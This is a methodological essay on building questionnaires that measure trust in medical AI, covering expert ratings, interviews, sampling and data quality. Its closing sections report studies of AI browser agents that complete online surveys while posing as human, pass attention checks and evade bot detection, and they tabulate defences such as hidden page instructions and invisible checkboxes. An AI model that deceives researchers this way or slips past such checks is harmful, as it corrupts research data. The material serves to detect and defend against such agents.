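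Tossing a coin is also a crude model of careless rating. The seven experts approved items in 191 of 280 judgements (68%). If they had approved items at that rate without reading them, the chance of exactly six experts approving a given item would be 0.22, four times the Pc in the table.

Larasati and colleagues call this index Cohen's kappa, which is a different statistic. Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree across many items, and it estimates chance agreement from how often each rater says yes. Suppose two experts rate 40 items, each calls 32 relevant, and they give the same rating to 32 (80%). Two raters who each say yes 80% of the time would agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

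The two statistics can give opposite results. If all seven experts reject an item, they agree perfectly, but its modified kappa is slightly below zero because nobody found it relevant. A reader who sees "Cohen's kappa" in the paper may conclude that the experts agreed with one another across the questionnaire, but the paper gives no figure for that. The name may come from *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, which recommends "Cohen's coefficient kappa" for this stage.

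### From 40 items to 16

Larasati and colleagues cut the items in three steps, and their published votes make it possible to follow each one.

| Dimension | Experts agreeing on items 1 to 5 | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 7, 6, 1, 4, 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Technical competence | 6, 5, 3, 5, 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Reliability | 6, 5, 5, 2, 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Helpfulness | 7, 6, 3, 1, 4 | 1 and 2 |
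| Personal attachment | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1 and 2 |
| User autonomy | 7, 6, 7, 5, 4 | 1 and 3 |
| Faith | 6, 6, 7, 4, 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Institutional credibility | 6, 6, 1, 4, 5 | 1 and 2 |

Larasati and colleagues first removed 16 items, leaving 24. Their stated rule was to drop items with a CVI below 0.7 and a kappa below 0.4, but only eight of the 16 meet both conditions. The other eight had four approvals each and a kappa of 0.410, which they label "Fair". In practice, the team applied the CVI alone and dropped every item with fewer than five approvals. This probably made no difference to the final scale, since every dimension had at least two items with more approvals. But anyone who followed the rule as written would have 32 items left at this point.

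Next, they dropped one item with five approvals from each of four dimensions (personal attachment, user autonomy, faith and institutional credibility), because each already had at least two items with six or seven approvals. That left 20 items.

Last, the team applied the same kappa to the clarity ratings and dropped one technical competence item and one reliability item for poor clarity. Faith and user autonomy still had three items each, so the team also dropped a faith item with only fair clarity and the user autonomy item with six approvals. This left 16 items, two for each dimension.

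The limit of two items per dimension explains some odd results. Six experts approved each of the last two items removed, but only five approved each of two items that were kept, one on technical competence and one on reliability. A faith item was removed because its clarity was only fair, meaning that four of the seven experts found it clear. A reliability item with fair clarity was kept because the alternative was worse.

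If the team had kept the 16 items with the most votes, technical competence and reliability would have had one item each, while user autonomy and faith would have had three each. Voting on items separately doesn't ensure that a scale is balanced across its dimensions, so someone has to look at the whole set.

The dimensions can have equal weight without having equal numbers of items, though. A researcher can average the items within each dimension and then average the eight results. The team could have kept the third items for user autonomy and faith, which would have made the scale two questions longer. With only two items per dimension, a dimension is left with one if the other later fails, and the factor analysis can test little. It would have been safer to have the experts remove only the clearly irrelevant items, and to choose among the other 24 after laypeople had answered them.

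### How much seven votes can tell

On a panel of seven, one vote changes an item's CVI by 0.14, so a threshold of 0.7 requires at least five approvals. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* suggests 0.78 as a sign of good content validity, and Larasati and colleagues call an item excellent above 0.79. Both of these require at least six approvals. In the first cut, eight of the 40 items had five approvals and eight had four, so a single changed vote could have moved any of these 16 across the 0.7 threshold.

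If we treat the seven experts as a random sample of all suitable experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would approve an item is 29% to 96% when five of the seven approve it, and 18% to 90% when four do. These intervals hardly distinguish the two items.

The experts did tell items apart to some extent. If all 40 items were equally good and every vote had a 68% chance of being an approval, the number of approvals per item would have a variance of about 1.5. The actual variance is 2.9, so chance alone would produce about half of the variation between items. The panel's votes are fairly reliable for judging an item with one approval or seven, but they are weak evidence about the many items in between.

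With a small panel, the number of approvals also doesn't show who disagreed. An item can pass with five approvals even if the two people who object are the only medical experts. For a scale about medical AI, their objections should count for more than two from different fields, and researchers can notice this only by looking at the individual ratings and comments.

Researchers often combine the item results into one CVI for the whole scale. *The content validity index* (2006) shows that they either average the items' CVIs or calculate the share of items that every expert approved, and that they don't always say which. For the 16 items of the Larasati scale, the average is 0.89, but the second method gives 0.38 because only six items had all seven experts' approval.

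Even the average makes the scale look better than it is, because the same votes were used to select the items. Across all 40 candidate items, the average was 0.68. Kopka and colleagues kept only items that at least nine of their ten experts found relevant, so their average could not have been below 0.9. A fair figure requires new ratings of the final items, which would also cover the final wording that Larasati and colleagues changed after the experts had voted. The experts' judgments of clarity need a separate check, because they accepted the word "appropriate" as clear and laypeople then interpreted it in several ways.

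### Rating in rounds

In the Delphi method, experts rate the items separately and send their answers to a coordinator, who reports the group's results back to them without names. The experts then rate the items again and can change their answers. Because they never meet and don't see who gave which rating, a famous professor can't sway the others by reputation. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first used the method for a military project.

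In *Preliminary Psychometric Scale Development Using the Mixed Methods Delphi Technique*, Dragostinov, Harðardóttir and colleagues used the Delphi technique to develop a scale of the propensity to trust other people, which they plan to use to study who trusts robots. They collected 178 items from existing questionnaires, and six team members reduced these to 47 through ratings and three weekly meetings. Then 28 experts rated the relevance of each item on a five-point scale and could comment after every ten items.

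An item reached consensus if at least 70% of the experts called it relevant and no more than 15% called it irrelevant. On a panel of seven, that would require at least five votes for relevance and allow only one objection. The second threshold is useful because it distinguishes experts who object from those who are undecided.

In the first round, 25 of the 47 items reached consensus. The team reworded seven items in response to comments, including four that had already reached consensus. About ten weeks later, 23 of the experts rated the 26 items that had been reworded or had not reached consensus. Each expert received a table of their own earlier answers with the group's mean and median.

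Only six of the 26 items reached consensus in the second round, and all six had been reworded. The 19 items that had failed earlier and kept their wording failed again. So seeing the group's opinion was not enough to bring the experts to consensus, and the gains came from acting on their comments. For example, 46% of the experts found an item relevant when it stated that other people live by the idea that honesty is the best policy. After the team added "Generally" to the start, 87% found it relevant.

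Better wording doesn't always raise an item's rating. The item "I expect other people to be honest and open" is double-barrelled, but when the team deleted "and open", the share of experts who found it relevant fell from 82% to 74%. With so few experts, the fall may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the experts had marked the original item down for asking about two things, which is another reason to collect comments as well as votes.

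Dragostinov and colleagues also overruled the vote, keeping six distrust items that had not reached consensus. They did so partly because some had come close and partly because distrust would otherwise have had few items. As with the two items per dimension in the Larasati scale, the researchers intervened to protect coverage, but here they marked the exceptions in their results.

Four of the 33 items on the final list are about whether people do what they say they will do, and two of those are identical except for the opening words "I feel that". Each is relevant when rated alone, so relevance ratings can't reveal the duplication. The experts also had less influence than the size of the panel suggests, because the team had removed 131 of the 145 discarded items before any outside expert saw the list.

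A larger panel makes each vote less decisive. One vote among 28 moves the result by less than four percentage points, compared with about 14 on a panel of seven. But this approach takes more time, and five of the 28 experts dropped out between rounds. A team with only seven experts could still run a second round by sending them the reworded items and asking what the scale leaves out.

People who are not experts can also contribute between rounds. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* describes a scale of household water insecurity in western Kenya. International experts gave three rounds of feedback, and the researchers held focus groups with local residents between rounds. The early questionnaires were open enough for both groups to shape the definition of water insecurity, and the later ones narrowed to possible items.

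## Interviewing laypeople about the items

In cognitive interviews, respondents explain how they understand an item and how they reach an answer. The interviewer uses these explanations to find faults in the item, not to learn whether the person trusts AI. In interviews about the Larasati scale, laypeople understood "appropriate" in the item about "appropriate methods" in four different ways, although at least six of the seven experts who reviewed the scale found the item clear.

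### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, following a model that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau published in 1984. People understand the item, recall what they know, form a judgement and choose one of the answers. They can go wrong at each step, especially if they know little about AI.

A man who has never knowingly used AI might watch a two-minute video about a skin cancer app and then have to rate this Larasati item from 1 to 7: "The AI system correctly uses the information I input to provide accurate results."

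The respondent may misunderstand the item, perhaps taking "information" to mean his name and age when it means the photograph of his mole. He has no experience with the app to recall, so he may think of a news story or another app. He also can't judge whether the results are accurate. Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, warn that people without an attitude may report "pseudo-opinions", and he might base his opinion on how professional the app looked. If the only options are degrees of agreement, he may choose 4 to say he has no idea, while his neighbour chooses 4 because she thinks the app is fairly accurate.

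In the data, all of these answers look like ordinary ratings, so the researcher has to ask people how they arrived at them.

### How an interview runs

The interviewer first shows the respondent what survey respondents will see, such as the video, and explains that the interview is testing the questionnaire, not the person. The respondent reads an item aloud, says whatever comes to mind while choosing a rating, and then restates the item in their own words.

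Asking interviewees to paraphrase the items matters because people are poor judges of whether they have understood something. The laypeople in the Larasati interviews generally said that the items made sense, but some gave conflicting explanations of the same word. The 30 laypeople who rated the TAIGHA items for clarity showed only that they felt they understood the items, and they may still have interpreted them differently.

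Next come probes, which are follow-up questions about particular steps. For the item about accurate results, they could include these:

| Step | Possible probe | An answer that would reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | "What information would you be giving the app?" | "My email address, I suppose." |
| Recall | "What were you thinking of when you answered?" | "My satnav. It's usually right." |
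| Judge | "How did you decide whether the results are accurate?" | "They wouldn't be allowed to sell it otherwise." |
| Choose | "Why did you pick 5 and not 4 or 6?" | "I always go a bit above the middle." |

The third answer is about regulation, which has its own dimension in the Larasati scale. If many people answered like this, the scores for technical competence and institutional credibility would rise and fall together, and a later analysis might suggest that the two dimensions are the same.

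Good probes are neutral. "Did you find the word 'input' confusing?" suggests a problem that the respondent may politely agree to.

The interviewer notes what each person said about each item and at which step any trouble arose. The researchers then compare the notes across people, rewrite the faulty items and test the new wording in another round of interviews. This round works best with new people, because anyone who has discussed the old item already knows what the researchers mean by it.

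### How many interviews are enough

Larasati and colleagues cite a recommendation of 5 to 15 interviews. A simple calculation shows what such numbers can achieve. If a share p of the population would misread an item, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees misreads it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With nine interviews, the chance of encountering a problem at least once is 87% if it affects one person in five, 61% if it affects one in ten, and 37% if it affects one in twenty. A 95% chance of encountering a problem that affects one person in ten requires 29 interviews. In a survey of 300 people, that problem would distort about 30 answers.

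The formula is optimistic because it assumes that interviewers notice every misreading and choose people at random. Larasati and colleagues recruited people through their personal and professional networks. Busch and colleagues found that 13.4% of the hospital patients they surveyed had never heard of AI. If nine of the surveyed patients were picked at random, there would be a 27% chance that all of them had heard of AI, and the chance would surely be higher for nine acquaintances of university researchers. Recruiting two or three people who know almost nothing about AI is therefore likely to be more useful than adding five more who resemble those already interviewed.

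It also helps to split the interviews into rounds. Doing five interviews, revising the items and then doing five more is better than doing ten in a single round, because the second group can test the new wording.

### What the Larasati interviews found

Larasati and colleagues report nine interviews of one to two hours each, but the age groups they list add up to twelve people (six under 30, three aged 30 to 45 and three over 45). The paper doesn't explain the difference.

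The interviewers first introduced participants to AI and its use in healthcare. Participants then read each item, said whether it made sense to them and explained it in their own words. The interviewers asked follow-up questions where needed. Larasati and colleagues concluded that participants mostly understood the items as intended but had trouble with three words.

| Word | How people understood it | Interview wording | Published wording |
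|---|---|---|---|
| appropriate | Ethical; effective; what human professionals use; taking data without permission | "uses appropriate methods to get results and to reach decisions" | "uses appropriate methods to get results" |
| style | Mostly as lifestyle | "suitable for my style" | "suits my preference" |
| vendor | One person was unsure what it meant and thought of food | "valid vendors" | "valid companies" |

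The authors had taken the word "style" from a dictionary, to mean a typical way of doing something. Some participants understood it that way, but one who liked yoga said yoga apps suited her style. A dictionary lists a word's possible meanings but doesn't show which one people will think of first.

The new wording for "style" and "vendor" is better, although it is unclear what makes a company "valid". The third revision did not fix the problem, because Larasati and colleagues shortened the item but kept "appropriate", which a participant had called "a bit too fluid". They report no second round of interviews, so nobody seems to have checked the new wording with laypeople before the survey.

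Suppose two people both think a cancer app is accurate but careless with personal data. One takes "appropriate" to mean effective and answers 6, and the other takes it to mean ethical and answers 3. Their opinions are identical, but their technical competence scores differ by 1.5 points because that dimension has only two items. Their total scores differ by 3/16, or about 0.2.

The last reading in the table may reverse the item's meaning. If someone thinks the item is about taking data without permission, strong agreement would be a complaint. This reading also suggests that at least one participant was thinking about privacy, which the scale leaves out.

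Later statistics are unlikely to reveal the fault. A person who takes "appropriate" to mean ethical will probably do so again an hour later, so the two answers will agree and the item will look reliable. People who like an app also tend to think it both effective and ethical, which keeps the item's correlations with the other items high. The problem would show up when only one of the two qualities changed. For example, if a developer added a clear consent form, the technical competence score could rise even though the app had become no more accurate. A possible replacement is "The AI system's way of working out my result is effective," which would also need testing.

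The interviews also seem to have missed the double-barrelled items. The item with "style" also included a part about feeling a sense of loss, and the published version still does. The procedure may explain this, because a participant can paraphrase both halves of such an item and the conflict appears only when they have to choose one number for two opinions. The paper describes participants explaining the items but not choosing ratings.

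### Thinking of maps while rating a cancer app

None of the participants had used medical AI, so they drew on apps they knew, such as Google Maps, Google Translate and Instagram's recommendations. Larasati and colleagues suggest that the scale might therefore work for AI systems in general.

The interviews show that people can make sense of the items while thinking of other apps, but not that the ratings would measure the same thing for those apps. A driver soon finds out whether the route was right, and a wrong one delays her by ten minutes, while someone whose app calls a mole harmless may not learn for years that it was mistaken. One of the faith items is about believing the system rather than oneself when unsure. Most people do that with directions in a strange city, but doing it with a possible cancer is far riskier.

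More likely, participants had nothing relevant to recall and substituted something familiar. If so, the interviews are good evidence of how people understand the items when they think about maps, but weaker evidence for the medical apps the scale was built for. The survey respondents watched a video of a medical app first, which probably reduced the problem. Showing the same video in the interviews and asking people which app they had in mind would have tested this. To find out whether the scale generalises, researchers would have to give it to people rating several kinds of AI and check that the items work the same way for each.

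### Trying items out on simulated people

Interviews take time, so some researchers now ask language models to play the respondents. De Duro and colleagues did this for TILLMI, their index of trust in large language models.

They wrote 160 prompts telling GPT-4 to impersonate an American. The persona's age, gender, education, household income and level of trust in language models varied from prompt to prompt. In the published example, the persona is a 22-year-old woman with a college degree and an income of about $11,000 who has used language models and does not trust them at all. Each prompt requested five separate sets of ratings for the eight draft items, which gave 800 sets in total. The model had to return only numbers.

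De Duro and colleagues then analysed the 800 sets as if people had produced them. They found two dimensions with one method and three with another, and in both cases the items within each dimension were very consistent (alpha above 0.85). Encouraged by these results, the team gave all eight items to 1,000 American adults between May and August 2024. They then dropped two items that were related to both dimensions in the real answers.

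The consistency of the simulated answers is weak evidence because the prompts practically guaranteed it. A persona who "clearly" distrusts language models will give low ratings to nearly any item about trusting them, and a trusting persona will give high ones. Pooling these answers makes the items correlate strongly, even if half of them are badly written. The five sets of answers from each prompt also came from the same persona, so there were at most 160 simulated people.

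The simulation also left out people with no experience of language models. The persona in the published prompt has such experience, and De Duro and colleagues don't list experience among the details that vary. Several items assume this experience, but almost half of the real respondents lacked it. Interviewing even one non-user would probably have revealed this problem, which the simulation could not.

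The answer options are also inconsistent. In one place the paper describes them as degrees of agreement, but the prompt and the table of human answers use a range from never to always experiencing something. If respondents saw the second version, they had to answer the odd question of how often they experience that "the last word is always mine". An interviewer who watched people choose an answer would have noticed this problem.

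GPT-4 and people answered that item differently, perhaps because people reacted only to its opening words. But the human answers are spread almost evenly over the five options (111, 87, 104, 103 and 116 people), which would also happen if some people responded to the first half of the item and others to the second. Ratings can't show which explanation is right, but asking a few people to paraphrase the item probably would.

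### Whether simulations find the problems people have

TILLMI used a simulated survey, but a model can also comment on the items in a simulated interview. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes a project that used such interviews to adapt American questionnaires for countries such as South Africa. The results were promising but also revealed problems.

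*LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) measured how many faults simulated interviews find in survey questions. The study used 20 questions with planted problems and seven European Social Survey questions as controls. The best simulated interview found 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. Testing 20 questions took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. However, the results depended heavily on the prompt and the model, and some models that found more problems also flagged many sound questions.

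This result is useful, but researchers can plant only the faults they already know about. The authors and most of the experts had not noticed the problem with "appropriate".

Roberts and colleagues used a checklist of 27 possible problems to compare models with human reviewers. Across 118 draft questions, GPT-4 found an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students who had written the questions found 6.3, and an expert found 12.1. GPT-4 was especially likely to miss double-barrelled questions and questions that people may not know enough to answer, both of which are common in trust scales for laypeople.

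The expert may have been too strict, since other experts disagreed with many of her judgements. GPT-4 is also an old model. On a subset of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, found 62% of the problems with memory, calculation and sensitive topics that the expert identified, while GPT-4 found 21%. Today's best models may well do better still.

More capable models won't necessarily be better at playing people who know little. In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), models expressed plausibly different preferences when they played people from different backgrounds, but the differences collapsed when they had to solve a problem in several steps. GPT-5 showed no statistically significant difference between personas (p = 1.000). A model told to play a retired bus driver who has never heard of AI may adopt his opinions but still understand words in the questionnaire that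 he wouldn't.

The best test of simulated answers so far points to the same weakness. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each based on a real person's answers to 258 questions. Before the 2026 survey began, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that the 2025 survey had not asked in the same form, ten of which had been asked in 2024. They compared these predictions with the 2026 answers of 1,161 residents.

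The simulation ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71), which could help identify trust-scale items that nearly everyone will agree with. It was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people (0.31, which could be chance). For a question about trust in Johns Hopkins University, the predicted mean was close to the real one (0.56 compared with 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the real answers had more than three times the predicted variance. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, likewise reports that AI estimates understate disagreement and tend to stereotype groups.

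The model also overestimated how much residents knew. It predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing about it. A similar error in simulating a trust survey would hide the people most likely to misunderstand the items. Bafna and colleagues did not test whether simulations can find questions that people misunderstand, and they recommend using simulations to decide which questions to test in interviews.

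It makes sense to have a model check the draft of a new trust scale, and to fix the obvious faults, before interviewing any respondents. The researchers can then spend their interview hours on people who have barely heard of AI, since these people seem hardest for a model to imitate.

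## Choosing the sample and running the survey

After revising the wording, researchers give the items to several hundred people. They must first define the target population, the people whose trust the scale will measure. For the Larasati scale, these are laypeople who might use AI to check their risk of cancer or another illness. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* recommends a varied sample that covers the full range of the target population. It also passes on the advice to include patients early when developing scales for use in clinics. The sample for a cancer app should therefore include older people, people who have had a worrying test result and people who seldom use new technology.

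Larasati and colleagues recruited 300 people in two weeks on Mechanical Turk, where they had also collected reactions to their vignette. They accepted only workers with "master" status, which Amazon grants for a strong record on earlier tasks. Of the respondents, 46% were between 30 and 40, and only 13% were over 50, although most cancers occur after 50.

### Whether online workers are laypeople

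People who do online tasks for money are used to unfamiliar software and have answered many questionnaires. People who have never heard of AI, like some of the hospital patients Busch and colleagues surveyed, are unlikely to hold master status on Mechanical Turk. Some workers may also be programmers or have labelled data for training AI. The Larasati survey recorded only gender and age group, so nobody can tell how many of the 300 respondents were laypeople or which countries they lived in.

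Average scores from an unrepresentative sample shouldn't be read as the public's level of trust. Correlations between items are usually less affected, but they can be distorted too. If nearly everyone in the sample is comfortable using apps, the understandability ratings will vary little and correlate weakly with everything else.

A few more questions would have shown who the respondents were:

| Question | What it shows |
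|---|---|
| Age in years, education, country and first language | Which groups are missing, and who may struggle with the English |
| "Have you ever studied AI or worked on building it?" | Whether the person is a layperson |
| How often the person uses AI and how much they know about it | The range of familiarity in the sample |
| Two or three factual questions about AI | Whether people judge their own knowledge accurately |
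| Experience of cancer, personally or in the family | Whether the topic matters to them |

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) asked 3,242 Americans to rate their AI expertise from 0 to 10 and then explain the rating in writing. The explanations help researchers interpret the ratings, because a 6 may mean a computer science degree to one person and daily chatbot use to another.

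### How many people

Larasati and colleagues cite several rules for sample size. Two of them require 5 or 10 respondents per item, which for 16 items means 80 or 160 people. Others recommend 200 to 300 people in total, regardless of the number of items. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* rates a sample of 100 as poor, 200 as fair, 300 as good, 500 as very good and 1,000 as excellent. The Larasati survey had 300 respondents, or almost 19 per item, which satisfies the other rules and counts as good on this scale.

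The rules are crude, though, because the number of people a factor analysis needs depends on the items. If two items measure the same factor and nothing else links them, their expected correlation is the product of their loadings. Weak loadings produce small correlations, which chance can easily swamp:

| Loading of each item | Expected correlation | 95% range with 80 people | 95% range with 300 people |
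|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.37 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

In a sample of 80 people, a researcher could find no correlation between two items that measure the same thing but only weakly. Strong items would appear correlated in almost any sample of that size.

The number of items per factor also affects how large a sample is needed, but the ratio rules adjust for it in the wrong direction. A dimension with four items has six correlations among them, so one odd value has little effect. Each Larasati dimension has two items and only one correlation. Doubling the scale to 32 items would estimate each factor more precisely with the same sample, yet the 10-to-1 rule would then require 320 people instead of 160.

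Complex models also need more data. The eight-dimension model has 60 unknown values: 16 loadings, 16 error variances and 28 correlations between dimensions. That leaves five respondents for each value. A single-factor model has only 32 unknown values, which leaves about nine respondents for each.

So a sample of 300 was reasonable for the main analysis, partly because most of the items turned out to have strong loadings. But it is small for other analyses, such as comparing age groups or exploring the structure in one half of the sample and testing it in the other. A team planning a new scale can estimate the sample size it needs better by simulation than by any rule. It can simulate data with the loadings it expects and check how often the analysis recovers the right structure at different sample sizes.

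### What respondents see before they answer

The respondents watched a two-minute video of a product then on the market and rated it on the 16 items. The products included SkinVision, which checks for skin cancer; Braster, which checks for breast cancer; and Babylon, a general health assessment that ran on Amazon's Alexa. Using several products makes it less likely that the results reflect the quirks of one app. But Larasati and colleagues report results only for all 300 respondents together and don't say how many watched each video.

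Pooling answers about different products can change the correlations between items. Suppose that among people who saw the same app, ratings of accuracy and liking each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.3. Equal numbers of people saw three apps, whose mean ratings were 4, 5 and 6 on both items. The differences between the apps add 0.67 to the variance of each item and to their covariance, so the pooled correlation is

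(0.3 + 0.67)/(1 + 0.67) = 0.58

If the means were only half a point apart, the pooled correlation would be 0.40. If the most accurate app were the least liked, with mean liking ratings of 6, 5 and 4, the pooled correlation would be −0.22. The correlation between people's opinions of any one app is the same in all three cases.

A factor analysis of pooled answers therefore mixes differences between people with differences between products. If one video was more impressive than the others, all eight dimensions would look more closely related than they are. Subtracting each product's mean from its ratings before the analysis removes this effect. Analysing each product separately would be better, but dividing 300 people among three products leaves about 100 for each, which is poor under the graded rule.

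A video shows everyone the same performance, which is why Scharowski and colleagues also used videos in an experiment, but it is a weak substitute for using the system. The autonomy item about feeling in control "when operating the various functions" makes little sense to someone who has only watched a video. The respondents also had nothing at stake, and about half of them were men, for whom breast cancer is a remote risk. With so little to base their answers on, people may answer all 16 items from a general impression of the video or of technology, which again would make the dimensions harder to tell apart. Larasati and colleagues partly addressed this in their second survey, whose participants tried out prototypes.

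A better first survey would let people use a working app and see it make a mistake. Where real medical risk would be unethical, researchers can pay a bonus for good decisions, so that following bad advice at least reduces what participants earn.

### Order and answer options

Respondents first gave their gender and age group, then answered two questions about their general trust in healthcare AI and their likelihood of using it. After that, they watched the video and rated the 16 items. Asking about general trust before the video was right, since an impressive app would have influenced the answers. However, people like to seem consistent, so someone who has just said they distrust medical AI may hesitate to praise an example of it.

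It is best to shuffle the scale's items for each person, because respondents may repeat their answer when the two helpfulness items appear together. Factual questions about AI belong after the trust items, because a person who has just failed a quiz may feel less able to judge the system.

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* reports that five to seven answer options give more reliable responses than two or three, and that the gain levels off after seven. It recommends seven for ratings that run between two opposites, so seven degrees of agreement suit these items. An "I can't tell" option would also have been useful, at least in a pilot. Some respondents would choose it to save effort, but if a third of all respondents chose it for the same item, the team would know that the video gives too little information to answer that item.

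### Careless answers

Some people click through a survey without reading it, and researchers have three common ways to find them. An attention check is an item with an obvious correct answer, such as "Please choose 2 for this statement." Response times can identify people who answered too quickly to have read the questions. The 16 Larasati items contain about 280 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at a fast 400 words a minute, so anyone who finished them in 20 seconds did not read them properly. Consistency checks compare answers that should agree or conflict.

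All 16 Larasati items are worded positively, so they allow few consistency checks. Larasati and colleagues included a reading check in their earlier vignette survey, but for the main survey they mention only the workers' master status and a code submitted at the end, which shows that a worker reached the last page but not that they read the items.

Careless answers do not always make a scale look worse. Imagine 270 careful respondents whose answers to the 16 items each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.2 on average. For items with equal variances, alpha is 16r/(1 + 15r), where r is the average correlation, so here it is 0.80. Now add 30 people who each pick one number from 1 to 7 at random and tick it for every item. Their answers have a variance of 4, and because each person's answers are identical, the covariance between any two items is also 4. If both groups have the same mean,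 the new average correlation is

(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4)/(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.45

and alpha rises to 0.93. The outcome depends on the kind of carelessness and on the wording of the items:

| The other 30 respondents | Alpha for all 300 |
|---|---|
| Answer as carefully as the rest | 0.80 |
| Tick one number throughout, all items positive | 0.93 |
| Tick one number throughout, half the items reversed | 0.68 |
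| Pick a new number at random for each item | 0.72 |

Thirty people who answer without reading the questions can thus make an acceptable scale look excellent and all its dimensions look alike. Nobody knows whether this happened in the Larasati data, because the study's design could not have revealed it.

Fraud by people can have the same effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data. The surveys were meant for Americans, but 96% of these respondents used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. Litman's team then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found real people, many with little English, who filled in surveys for a living. They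 said yes more often than no, probably because a yes is more likely to qualify someone for a paid study. They would therefore get high trust scores on a scale where agreement always counts as trust.

### AI agents as respondents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model controls a browser and completes tasks by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one to fill in surveys. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with a general prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it received an age, education, income and other traits, and it kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones. It paused as if reading, moved the mouse and made occasional typing mistakes.

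The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time. Reversed items did not expose it either. Its answers had an alpha of 0.99 on an established scale of how much people enjoy thinking, so agents like this could inflate internal consistency even more convincingly than people who tick the same number for every item.

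Westwood ran the agent on his own surveys, which shows what agents can do but not how often they do it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent on a commercial panel would also need an account with a believable history and would have to evade the company's monitoring repeatedly. They distinguish this from the much simpler case of a person who asks a chatbot for help with a few answers. One author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

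Estimates differ on how common agents are. Andrew Gordon of Prolific led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere, and the detected responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's complaint that outsiders cannot test the tool.

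Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on seven platforms. Their preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports failure rates from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, between 4% and 40% of respondents were agents. Those estimates are probably too high, because careless people at home will fail more often than people a researcher is watching. Both studies still find the worst results on Mechanical Turk, and no team should now use it to build a scale.

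The Larasati survey's responses probably did not come from AI agents. The survey presented Babylon as a product on the market, so it most likely ran before Babylon collapsed in 2023 and before agents could complete questionnaires well.

Chatbot help is more common than full automation. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying and pasting during a survey on drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Based on these records and respondents' own admissions, they suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. Only 67.4% of the suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these respondents used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, they would harm a trust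 scale, which consists almost entirely of clicked answers, through carelessness rather than by submitting a chatbot's opinions. The suspected users took longer than the others, if anything, so a minimum completion time would not have caught them.

### Which remedies work

Rilla and colleagues had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Xu and Malkin tested the browser agents of Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, giving each 30 runs on every version of their survey. Their results on the main remedies, with Westwood's, were as follows:

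| Remedy | Result with AI agents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Passed 99.8% of the time | Westwood |
| Cloudflare's automatic bot detection | Caught none of the nine agents | Rilla and colleagues |
| Recording paste events | Caught two agents every time and seven never | Rilla and colleagues |
| Instruction hidden in the page's code | The best version caught five agents every time and four never | Rilla and colleagues |
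| Checkbox invisible to people | Caught every agent at least once, in 3% to 100% of runs | Rilla and colleagues |
| Asking respondents not to use AI | Claude and Gemini refused all runs; Perplexity completed 7 of 30 | Xu and Malkin |
| Asking whether AI filled in the survey | Agents admitted it in 61 of 63 completed surveys | Xu and Malkin |

The last result depends on what the agent's user wants. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to identify as human, and only one of the nine regularly admitted using AI. Gemini also refused the ordinary version of the drone survey because its consent form made clear that the researchers wanted human answers. A plain request therefore takes almost no effort and stops some agents, but it doesn't stop a determined user.

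Preventing people from pasting text worked badly when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. They found that 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and at least 27.5% of the participants still seemed to have used a chatbot.

In the survey Rilla and colleagues used, AI agents gave ratings close to human ones, including on trust in AI, but their written answers differed a great deal from people's. A survey made up only of ratings therefore gives researchers very little evidence for telling agents from people. One open question after the video, such as "What did the app do, and what would worry you about using it?", would give researchers some text to check and also show whether people had watched.

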